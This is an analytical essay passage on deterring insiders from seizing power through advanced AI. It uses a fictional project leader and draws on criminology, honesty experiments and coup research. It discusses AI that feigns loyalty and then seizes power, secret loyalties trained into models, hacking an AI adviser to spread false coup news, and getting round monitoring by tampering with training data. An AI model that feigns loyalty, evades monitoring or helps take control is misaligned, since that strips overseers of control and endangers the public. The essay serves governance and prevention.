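AI could start such a slide even if no one had yet changed sides. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most of the armed forces consult and using it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. An officer who believed this would think that joining was unlikely to be punished and that holding out was quite dangerous.

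AI's ability to replace people should also discourage accomplices. Forethought warns that, after a coup, the new ruler could replace even their closest allies with AI. A colleague who foresees this has little reason to help and may have enough evidence to report the plot.

The AI systems are a further danger to the insider. Forethought suggests that a coup might succeed with AI that only pretends to be loyal and later seizes power for itself. Suppose Reeves thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of this, and that it would be as bad for him as prison. Success is then worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = 110 instead of 200, and if failure is certain to be punished, his threshold rises from 33 per cent to about 48 per cent. Because this risk makes success worth less to him, evidence that AI systems are hard to control might restrain him more than a longer sentence would.

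Rival companies can make an attempt to seize control less likely to succeed and more likely to be discovered, though they cannot imprison anyone. Forethought proposes that several projects of similar ability could supply AI systems to monitor one another in sensitive settings. This safeguard disappears if one project gets far ahead, and Forethought considers the risk of a seizure serious even with several comparable companies.

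### Threats from other states

A foreign government is the punisher most likely to survive a coup. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a stand-off that may soon exist between major powers, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so a state that tries to build AI capable of dominating its rivals can expect them to disable the project first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and poisoned models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. It cites precedents including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

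Rivals would carry out these threats before the project succeeded, so success would not cancel them. The threats deter an individual insider mainly by denial, though. Destroying a data centre would ruin Reeves's chances of taking power, but his employer and his country would bear most of the loss.

The arrangement also depends on conditions that fit states better than people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and have enough capacity to sabotage them. A foreign intelligence service can look for a giant data centre, but it is unlikely to spot a secret loyalty that Reeves's own government has missed. It would attack Project Prometheus because the project was powerful, whether or not Reeves was honest.

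Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better surveillance and security made AI projects resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation. It is hard to imagine a government firing missiles at a nuclear power because one of that country's scientists might be planning a coup.

Once the coup had happened, other governments would have stronger reasons to act. Patell and Guest argue that states fearing for their survival might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. Such states would presumably trust a usurper even less than an elected president. But Reeves might by then command the country's nuclear weapons, and retaliation would kill people who had no part in his plot, so he could reasonably doubt that anyone would do it. Sanctions and asset freezes are more believable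 threats, but they would be far less painful to someone who controls a large economy.

According to Patell and Guest, a state that gained a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system, and other countries' disapproval could become negligible. They think some deterrent would remain, because ruling as a tyrant could be much less attractive than leading a prosperous and respected country. They also doubt that a state could gain such an advantage, since it would have to meet several demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. If they are right about this, someone who seized a single country would still have to fear foreign powers.

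### A race without retaliation

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which fear of disaster has no effect at all. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes everything and the loser cannot retaliate. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. Write V for the value of winning, a for the chance that the system is safe, D for the cost of ruin and I for the investment. The two positions are then worth

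Leading: aV − (1 − a)D − I

Following: −(1 − a)D

The loss from ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever aV exceeds I, however large that loss would be.

Suppose the investment is 10, ruin would mean a loss of 1,000, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Each state prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from ruin raises the region's upper limit to 2,020 but doesn't change the incentive to race.

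Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that holds its fire survives. A first strike is worthwhile only when aV > (1 − a)D + I, where a is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Apart from the investment term I, this is the same as the condition for an insider's attempt, with D in place of cS, because in both cases retaliation follows only if the attempt fails.

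An individual insider is usually closer to the nuclear attacker than to the racing state. Honest employees do not go to prison, so the risk of prison still counts when an insider weighs attempting a takeover against staying honest. Tan's result applies to harms that insiders expect to suffer whether or not they attempt a takeover. If two executives each believe the other is about to seize power, both might ignore the danger of an AI disaster, but each would still have reason to fear going to prison. The assumption that the winner escapes retaliation fits Reeves if his victory is complete, but it does not fit someone who has only captured a company.

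In one extension of the model, a competitor who trusts their own precautions more than a rival's has an extra reason to go first. This reason, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", grows with the size of the disaster they fear. The extension fits people as well as states, so an insider who is sincerely worried about AI could be more willing to take control of it.

Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AI. The developer would deposit money with an independent custodian beforehand and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Tan concedes that a competitor might think total dominance is worth losing even a large deposit.

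An AI company could hold a senior insider's shares on similar terms, but losing them would matter little to someone who had just won control of a country. Patell and Guest observe that sums which look enormous today may seem trivial after AI has multiplied a state's wealth. The deposit would deter more if the insider forfeited it for an earlier step, such as switching off the monitoring on a model, while the money still mattered and the custodian was still free to keep it.

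## What studies of crime and cheating find

The calculations so far assume that insiders weigh the odds and stakes carefully, but premise 1 requires only that they weigh gain against punishment, however roughly. Nobody has studied whether people who could seize control with AI do this, but criminologists and economists have studied the same question for decades in thieves, drug users, managers and volunteers playing games for small sums.

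### Being caught matters more than the sentence

Offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of punishment. Becker's model predicts the opposite for people who dislike risk. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of economic research mainly from the previous twenty years, found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or more attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. In a separate study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10 per cent more police would cut the total cost of crime by about 5 per cent.

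Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, came to much the same view, and Nagin has since made it more precise. Offenders go to prison only if the police catch them, prosecutors charge them, and courts convict them and choose a prison sentence. Suppose the police catch 40 per cent of offenders, prosecutors charge 80 per cent of those caught, and courts convict 75 per cent of those charged and imprison half of those convicted. The chance of prison is then 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 12 per cent. Raising any of these figures by a tenth would raise the chance of prison by a tenth. But nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of being caught, so Nagin attributes the deterrent effect to the certainty of apprehension. He says this research does not show whether it would help to make prison mandatory for people the police have already caught.

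Nagin suggests that arrest may deter people because they lose friends, jobs and reputation whatever the court decides. Suppose an engineer who is caught would lose 60 units in career and friendships, and another 40 from prison. If the chance of being caught is 0.2 and everyone caught goes to prison, the expected loss is 20. Doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 40, while doubling the loss from prison raises it only to 28. The difference would be greater for a well-known executive, who has more to lose from exposure. Becker's model is therefore consistent with the finding if S includes disgrace as well as the sentence.

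For a would-be usurper, the equivalent of being caught is having a failed attempt detected. Detection is the first step toward punishment, so it affects c, the chance of punishment after failure. If insiders resemble other offenders, a company would deter more of them by making sure it notices failed attempts than by lobbying for longer sentences.

### Guards in Buenos Aires

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities with more crime tend to hire more officers. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, cite a 1988 survey in which 18 of 22 papers found either no relationship between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. To separate cause from effect, researchers need a change in policing unrelated to the local crime rate.

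On 18 July 1994 terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, killing 85 people. A week later the government put 24-hour police guards on Jewish and Muslim institutions throughout the country. Di Tella and Schargrodsky collected records of car thefts in three neighbourhoods with 876 blocks, including 37 blocks that contained a guarded building. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75 per cent compared with the rest of the neighbourhoods, but the guards made no measurable difference one or two blocks away. Locking up car thieves would have reduced thefts on every block, so the researchers concluded that the guards were deterring thieves.

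In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the same data and doubted this finding. The authorities had banned parking outside guarded buildings, which left fewer cars to steal, and had moved officers from ordinary duties to guard duty. Thieves could also move to nearby unguarded blocks. To check for this, the researchers split the unguarded blocks into those within three blocks of a guarded building and those farther away. Thefts rose on the near blocks relative to the guarded ones, while the guarded and distant blocks showed little difference. This is consistent with the guards having moved thefts rather than prevented them, but the researchers thought the data too weak for a firm conclusion.

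Extra policing in one place can reduce crime without moving much of it elsewhere. Nagin describes an experiment in Minneapolis that roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots and reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Seven of the nine such evaluations in one review found significant reductions, and none found that much crime had moved to neighbouring streets. A burglar who meets a patrol may go home, but an insider with one overriding aim and years to plan would probably look for another route. For example, if a company monitors changes to its training code but not to its training data, the insider can tamper with the data.

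Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops people from attempting a crime. He found little evidence that quicker responses to emergency calls or better investigations make arrest more likely. Robbery rose sharply when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944. Fraud was less affected, as street patrols do much less to prevent it.

A guard standing beside a parked car makes a thief more likely to be arrested and less likely to get away with the car. Some of the effect that criminologists attribute to the certainty of punishment is therefore deterrence by denial. The studies can't be used to measure how much, because a thief who walks past a guarded car might be thinking about prison or about the difficulty of driving the car away. This hardly matters for ordinary crime, but an insider who succeeds in seizing control escapes punishment,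 so only the difficulty of succeeding would restrain one who was confident of avoiding prison. The best evidence that deterrence works may depend a good deal on measures that would work even without the threat of punishment.

### Longer sentences

Italy provided an unusually clean test of how the severity of punishment affects crime. In July 2006 its parliament took three years off the sentence of almost every prisoner, and nearly 22,000 people were released on 1 August. Anyone who committed another crime within five years had to serve the pardoned part of the old sentence on top of the new one. For example, one man with a four-year sentence might have had 10 months left when he was released, and another with the same sentence might have had 30. If both reoffended, the second would face 20 months more than the first, only because he had entered prison later.

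Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 25,814 people released early from prison, for up to seven months. Each extra month that a person would have to serve if they reoffended reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3 per cent of the average rate, so 20 extra months would reduce it by about 3 percentage points. Someone with more of the same sentence left has also spent less time in prison, which might affect their behaviour. But Drago and colleagues cite earlier estimates that more time served either leaves reoffending unchanged or reduces it, in which case their figures would if anything understate the effect of the threat. They calculate that a 10 per cent increase in the expected sentence would reduce reoffending by about 7 per cent.

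This is much better evidence that severity deters than most studies provide. It also fits Becker's model well, because the law gave each person a specific extra penalty and they responded to its size. However, people whose original sentences had been relatively long did not seem to be deterred.

Tests of other penalties have been less encouraging. California's "three strikes" law threatened people with at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence. Helland and Tabarrok, whose work Nagin describes, compared people with two strikes against people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time served, but those with two strikes were arrested about 20 per cent less often. Nagin calls the effect moderate and notes that, by Helland and Tabarrok's estimate, imprisoning someone for 25 years probably costs far more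 than the crimes it deters.

Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. They found a decline so small that it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found that when young men reached the age of adult responsibility, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by only 5.2 percentage points, and she found no convincing change in how much crime they admitted to. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect either.

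Nagin reconciles these results by supposing that each additional year in prison deters less than the one before, as Posner's point about discounting would suggest. He supports this with an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made many people pay the court fines they owed. An insider considering a seizure of control already faces a very long sentence, so there is little reason to think that lengthening it would have much effect.

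The death penalty may not deter murder either, though the evidence is easy to overstate. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review written for a US military project on deterrence, Tyler (2024) treats decades of failure to find an effect as strong evidence that there isn't one. The National Academy of Sciences reached the weaker conclusion that existing research is "uninformative" about whether executions increase murder, decrease it or have no effect (quoted by the National Institute of Justice).

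Very severe penalties can also make crimes worse. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed three-strikes laws. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, compared homicide rates across states over time and found that the laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run. They suggest that a few criminals who feared a life sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. Other changes in those states might explain part of the rise, but the suggested motive is plausible. An insider who has planted a secret loyalty in an AI and already faces life in prison might likewise decide that going through with the seizure of control is safer than stopping.

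### Whether speed helps

Tyler ranks the swiftness of punishment second to its certainty and ahead of its severity. Nagin is less sure about swiftness, partly because few researchers have managed to measure its effect. He also finds the theory ambiguous. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person who dreads prison might reasonably want to get it over with. Delay may therefore make a sentence worse for some offenders, rather than weakening the threat as is usually assumed.

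The best-known attempt to make punishment swift and certain is HOPE, a programme that began in Hawaii in 2004. Courts ordered frequent random drug tests for people on probation and immediately jailed those who failed, usually for a few days. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported a randomised trial in which people on the programme were 55 per cent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime over the following year. The results impressed many American courts, and the approach spread.

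The HOPE programme did not work so well outside Hawaii. Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, tested it on about 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas and found no overall reduction in arrests compared with ordinary probation. The courts had mostly carried out the programme as intended, so careless administration does not adequately explain the result. The Hawaiian judge's personal authority may have contributed to the programme's success there, or ordinary probation in Hawaii may have been unusually lax. Either way, fast and predictable penalties do not reliably change behaviour, even among people who have been told exactly what will happen to them.

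### What offenders know about their chances

A threat can influence only people who know about it. According to the National Institute of Justice, harsher sentences achieve so little partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Tyler therefore concentrates on the risk that people perceive, which often differs greatly from the real one. He concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment usually has a statistically significant but weak effect on behaviour. In one study of drug laws, perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's drug use.

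Tyler says law enforcement depends heavily on people overestimating their risk of being caught, and that publicity can make them overestimate it more. When the authorities announced crackdowns on drunken driving, fewer people drove drunk, but offending returned to its old level as drivers learned that the true risk was still low.

AI insiders would be harder to bluff than drivers. Someone who helped build a company's monitoring system knows how often anyone reads the logs, and a chief executive can ask. A junior employee may know much less and be easier to frighten with talk of constant surveillance. But no insider has past seizures of control to learn from, as a burglar can learn from friends who were caught. Insiders have to guess q, the chance of success, and c from very little evidence, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence.

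People may also ignore small risks. Tyler cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a risk of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 per cent. An insider might have a 10 per cent chance of success and stand to gain half as much from it as they would lose from punishment (S). If the authorities would punish one failure in ten, the insider's expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of S and their expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of S, so the model predicts that they will stay honest. But their overall chance of punishment is only 9 per cent, and if they treat that as no risk, they will go ahead.

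If such a threshold exists, modest improvements in detection might have no effect until the chance of being caught becomes serious. Tyler therefore recommends concentrating enforcement on a few places and people. For an AI project, that would mean much closer monitoring of the few people who can change how the strongest models are trained than of everyone else.

### Managers and professionals

Most of this research concerns street crime. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Raskolnikov (2020) complains that the criminal deterrence literature may be contributing to America's "singular focus" on such crime. People who run AI projects are more like corporate offenders, who are educated and employed and have reputations to protect. They also have time to think. Tyler notes that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for those committed in the heat of the moment. Training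 a secret loyalty into a model takes planning, so premise 1 probably describes insiders better than it describes most violent criminals.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of laws, fines, inspections and other measures, and found little sign that law or punishment alone deterred much corporate offending. Regular inspections combined with education showed more promise, and combinations of several measures did best. Many of the studies were weak, and a company's behaviour can differ from that of the individuals who run it. Still, the promise of inspections is consistent with the finding that police deter crime mainly by being present.

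In *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, Paternoster and Simpson (1996) gave business students descriptions of individual managers who fixed prices, paid bribes, falsified sales figures or broke pollution rules. The students said how likely they would be to do the same, how likely they thought punishment was, and how wrong they considered the act. Among those who strongly disapproved of an offence, estimates of what they stood to gain or lose made almost no difference to how likely they said they were to commit it. Those with weaker moral objections did respond to the threat of legal penalties and disgrace.

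Students may act differently at work than they say they would when asked about an imaginary bribe. But if the finding holds, many people never treat a serious crime as an option, and premise 1 describes only the rest, who would consider one if they stood to gain. The threat of punishment is meant to restrain these same people, so having many honest insiders does little to make the threat more effective.

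Employers can reward people as well as punish them. Tyler observes that the law offers hardly any rewards for obeying it, whereas studies of workplaces find that incentives usually influence people more than sanctions do. In one study of employees, incentives and sanctions both affected whether people followed the rules, but it was mainly incentives that affected how well they did their jobs. Chalfin and McCrary's finding about legal jobs is consistent with this. An AI company could make honesty more attractive by paying a large bonus to staff who leave with a clean record. That might well dissuade an engineer from selling a secret, but it would hardly tempt someone who values control far more than money.

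### Whether bigger prizes produce more cheating

Premise 3 depends on the size of the prize, and premise 1 implies that a bigger prize should tempt more people. Economists have tested this with a game in which participants roll a die in private and report the number, and the experimenter pays them according to the report. At $1 per point, honest participants earn $3.50 on average, while those who always claim a six earn $6.

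*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the example, they would receive only about $4.10 on average. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which people care only about money and punishment, because nobody could prove that any individual had lied. The average amount of lying also hardly changed as the largest possible gain varied from a few cents to about $50.

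Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and Cheating*, tested whether larger prizes lead people to lie more. In one version of their experiment, participants rolled a die and reported the result. Raising the prize as high as $50 did not lead them to lie more, perhaps because they worried that someone might find out what they had rolled. In the other version, participants thought of a number before rolling the die, and won if they said that the two matched. Nobody could expose a lie, because only the participant knew the number. People lied more often in this version, and a larger prize led more of them to lie.

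The second version of the experiment closely resembles the situation of an insider who expects to escape exposure. Its results suggest that some people resist larger rewards for lying partly because they fear looking dishonest, and that the size of the reward matters more once that fear is gone. A secret loyalty that no auditor could detect would remove some of that fear. But the lies in the experiment harmed nobody in particular, whereas an insider seizing control would be acting against colleagues and fellow citizens.

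People can become more honest as the stakes rise when dishonesty would harm a particular person. For *Civic Honesty around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Staff contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money, and 51 per cent of the time when it held the equivalent of $13.45. In the three countries where the researchers also tried $94.15, the rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger.

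Cohn and colleagues had asked people to predict the results, and most expected fuller wallets to disappear more often. They explain the opposite result partly by concern for the owner and partly by people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which grows with the sum. In terms of the insider's choice, moral reluctance to take the money grew faster than the money's appeal. If the same happened with power, a larger prize would not necessarily mean a larger G, since taking over a country is a much graver wrong than taking over a committee.

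That protection depends on the insider seeing the act as theft. Dr Reeves, the fictional project leader, believes he is preventing a war, so both his conscience and his ambition would push him toward seizing control. And even in the most honest group in the wallet experiment, more than a quarter of the people given a wallet never messaged its owner.

### Legitimacy and conscience

Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they think they ought to. If they see an authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to make rules and decisions, they feel a duty to obey even when nobody is watching. He reports that legitimacy affects compliance more than the risk of punishment does, and that researchers have found the same for courts, police and everyday laws.

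Legitimacy depends more on whether people think an authority acts fairly than on whether it gives them what they want. According to Tyler, people judge fairness mainly by whether they have a chance to be heard, whether decisions are consistent and unbiased, whether they are treated with respect, and whether the authority shows good intentions. An AI company that wanted its staff to accept tight restrictions could therefore consult them, explain its reasons and apply the same rules to executives. People who see an authority as legitimate are also more willing to report crimes, which could raise the chance that a colleague exposes a plot.

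Some of this evidence may overstate what authorities can achieve by acting fairly. Law-abiding people may simply think better of the law, in which case improving other people's opinion of it would not make them more law-abiding. The effect of fair treatment on an insider who wants to seize control of powerful AI is even less certain. A chief executive might respect the company's board but despise the government, or consider both unfit to control the technology.

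Conscience has one great advantage over a court here, because it can still punish an insider who succeeds. Someone who believes it is wrong to rule without consent will still believe so after defeating the police, and can foresee that guilt would make power worth less to them. For this person, premise 4 removes only the outside punishment.

The loss of other people's consciences as a check may matter more, since an insider with an obedient AI workforce has to overcome only their own scruples. Evidence that most people are fairly honest is therefore much more reassuring about an attempt that needs a thousand people than about one that needs a single person. If an attempt needed ten accomplices, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would be about one in a thousand.

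Threats can also weaken conscience. Tyler describes research suggesting that when an authority penalizes an act, people may start to consider only whether the act is worth the penalty, and stop thinking about whether it is right. Monitoring that treats loyal employees as suspects could similarly teach them that the company expects them to behave only when watched. But close policing and fair treatment can work together. In one study that Tyler cites, police who had learned to treat people fairly patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while their legitimacy rose.

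Tyler says that weighing costs and benefits is not usually central to terrorism, that ordinary deterrence is not an effective way to end it, and that a sense of injustice contributes a great deal to it. He also describes this research as underdeveloped. Someone who planned to seize control for a cause might resemble a terrorist more than an embezzler in this respect. They would then be one of the zealots whom premise 1 leaves out, and heavier penalties would not deter them either.

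### From small stakes to enormous ones

Applying these studies to an AI insider requires a very large extrapolation. A prize of $10 trillion is 200 billion times the $50 that Kajackaite and Gneezy offered. The wallet experiment shows that honesty can increase with the stakes between $13 and $94, but it would be rash to assume that this trend continues when the prize is control of a country. The thieves Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied could hope to gain a car, and none of the offenders in these studies could expect that success would let them abolish the police.

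The people in these studies also differ from the insiders who might seize control of powerful AI. Prisoners, teenagers and students are probably more impulsive than a chief executive who has spent twenty years building a company, and they have less to lose, which suggests that the executive would respond more readily to a credible threat. But executives may be more confident in their own judgement and, as Pikulina and Tergiman suggest of people in authority generally, more attracted to power, which could make them harder to deter. No experiment has measured the combined effect of these traits when the prize is control.

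If guards really did prevent 75 per cent of car thefts on the blocks they watched, the city was much better off, even though the other quarter still happened. But one successful seizure of control over AI could be irreversible, so what matters is how the least deterrable person with the necessary access would behave. We can learn little about that person from an average. In Abeler and colleagues' data, people took an average of one quarter of what they could have gained by lying. That could mean that everyone lied slightly or that a quarter of people lied as much as they could. Both kinds of liar appear in such experiments, and a company could not use the average to work out which kind it had promoted.

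## What coups show about threats of punishment

Coups are the crime most like an insider's seizure of control over powerful AI. The people who attempt them already have access to the state's weapons, they stand to gain control of a whole country, and failure often means death or a long prison sentence. Plotters who succeed also take charge of the courts that would have tried them.

### How often plotters win

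Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting leader. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and mutinies that do not threaten the leader. It also excludes self-coups, in which sitting leaders take powers the law does not give them. Excluding self-coups matters for AI because a chief executive who secretly uses a company's models for private ends resembles a leader staging a self-coup as much as an officer trying to overthrow one.

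Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses their definition, counts 491 attempts since 1950. In the same dataset, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes up to 2024. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial revisions would follow. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses broader categories and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

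Roughly half of all coup attempts have succeeded, which suggests that most plotters wait for reasonable odds, as people would if the prize and the punishment were of similar size. Someone who would gain 100 times what a court could take away should act on a 1 per cent chance of success. If many officers valued power that highly and acted accordingly, there would be many hopeless attempts, and far fewer than half would succeed overall.

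The success rate has other explanations, however. An officer with enormous ambitions might also wait for better odds, because a failed attempt could be their last. And a leader willing to gamble on a 1 per cent chance still has to find followers willing to do the same.

### The price of failure

Powell and Thyne's dataset records whether a coup attempt succeeded but not what happened to plotters who failed, so the evidence on their fate comes mostly from individual cases. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists prison, exile and death among the risks to plotters and adds that some governments also punish their families.

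Within a week of the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities had detained 7,423 military personnel, including 118 of the country's 358 generals and admirals, according to ISDP's *Post-Putsch Narratives and Turkey's Curious Coup*. Some were conscripts, most of whom apparently thought they were on an exercise.

Failed plotters sometimes escape punishment because another coup rescues them. Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer, was in custody after a failed uprising in May 1979 when other soldiers freed him, overthrew the government and made him head of state. The chance of punishment after failure (c) depends on whether the government lasts long enough to carry out the sentence. Coups are most common in unstable countries, where plotters have good reason to doubt that the government will last that long.

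### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing Power*, a book on why some coups succeed, the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of these as situations in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh rejects two older views, one that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and the other that it is an election in which officers back the side they prefer.

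*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers who had fought for or against several coups. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side they thought would win, to protect themselves and the soldiers under their command.

An officer's expectations about whether a coup will succeed can matter more than the penalty for joining it. Suppose he would lose 100 by backing a coup that fails, and would also lose 100 by staying loyal to a government that falls. He joins if he thinks the coup has a better than 50 per cent chance of success. If the government doubles the penalty for failed rebels to 200, he joins only if he puts the chance above 67 per cent, and if the penalty is 400, above 80 per cent. But if the plotters convince him that they are 95 per cent certain to win, only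 a penalty above 1,900 would keep him loyal.

Plotters therefore try to seize the main television and radio stations and announce that they have already won. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh explains that such claims are usually premature, but become true when unit commanders believe them and start supporting the new rulers. He thinks the Turkish plotters of 2016 made a mistake by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who appears in person is more convincing, because people assume he would risk punishment only if he expected to win. The threat of punishment can thus help a coup by making its leader's confidence believable.

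False expectations can also defeat the stronger side. According to Singh, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble and that their troops were deserting. The plotters were almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

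Orbach accepts the general theory but doubts that beliefs about who will win explain everything. Seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana, and his wider data begin in 1950, after several important European and Japanese cases. In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers devoted to Hitler would not turn against him while he lived. Once it was clear that he had survived, assurances that the whole army had joined the coup were no longer credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and few Japanese officers would defy a man they considered divine.

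These cases fit a broader version of Singh's theory in which officers' loyalties help determine who they expect to win. In Turkey, the rebels made a broadcast, but President Erdoğan still reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Such visible resistance makes it hard to persuade an army that a coup has already succeeded.

In Japan, too, plotters undeterred by the threat of punishment gave up when success looked unlikely. In the early 1930s, a society of mid-ranking officers planned to kill the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. They presumably knew from the start that they risked execution, but Orbach reports that they abandoned the plan when they realised that senior generals would not support them or might resist.

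### Separating the motive from the opportunity

Coups could become less common because governments are stronger or because fewer people want to overthrow them, and counting coups is not enough to tell which. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, built a statistical model to separate the effects of these two causes and of the quality of plotters' information.

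The model has two stages. In the first, a coup attempt takes place if the average benefit to the people who might take part is above zero. In the second, each of them receives an imperfect signal of the regime's strength and decides whether to join. Strength means the share of potential participants needed to topple the regime, so a regime with a strength of 0.5 falls if half of them join. Those who join gain b if the coup succeeds and lose k if it fails. A person is undecided when the chance of success equals

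k / (b + k)

When the signals are almost perfect, the coup topples any regime weaker than b / (b + k). This is the threshold for an insider's attempt, with b in place of the gain G and k in place of cS, the expected punishment after failure. If b and k are equal, the coup topples every regime with a strength below 0.5. Doubling the loss from failure, k, would save regimes with a strength between a third and a half, so in theory harsher punishment protects a government.

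Baker and colleagues applied the model to Cline Center data on about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Coups were less attractive in countries that were richer, grew faster, were more democratic or had older political systems. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation cut the number of coups by about 7 per cent.

Baker and colleagues' estimates of regime strength were less precise. Regimes with more "coup-proofing", meaning arrangements to protect a ruler from the army, appeared weaker. The researchers suggest that rulers who are already in danger adopt such measures, just as cities with more crime hire more police. In their simulations, better information hardly changed how often coups happened or succeeded. It mainly reduced the number of coups that attracted many participants and still failed, from about three to one.

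The model cannot show whether punishment deters coups, because Baker and colleagues set the cost of failure at 1 for every country and year. Any real difference in penalties would instead appear as a difference in the estimated benefit. For example, if democracies catch failed plotters more reliably, the model might record this as a weaker desire to rebel. The model also assumes that the regime's strength does not affect whether anyone attempts a coup, which is strange if, as Singh argues, expectations of success are decisive.

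Baker and colleagues also compared coups by how much support they had. Of 82 with broad popular backing, 71 succeeded, while all 198 narrow conspiracies failed. The second result may not show that small plots usually fail, because the Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from successful coups, so a small plot that succeeded would probably not appear among the 198.

### Setting armed forces against one another

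Many rulers try to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means maintaining presidential guards, militarised police or militias that can fight the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this strategy with data on security forces across many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist them, and less because it makes a plot harder to coordinate across different forces.

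Counterbalancing does not necessarily make coup attempts less common. De Bruin (2020) warns in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that the regular army may rebel because it resents its new rivals. An earlier paper of hers found that counterbalancing often provoked the coups it was supposed to prevent, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*.

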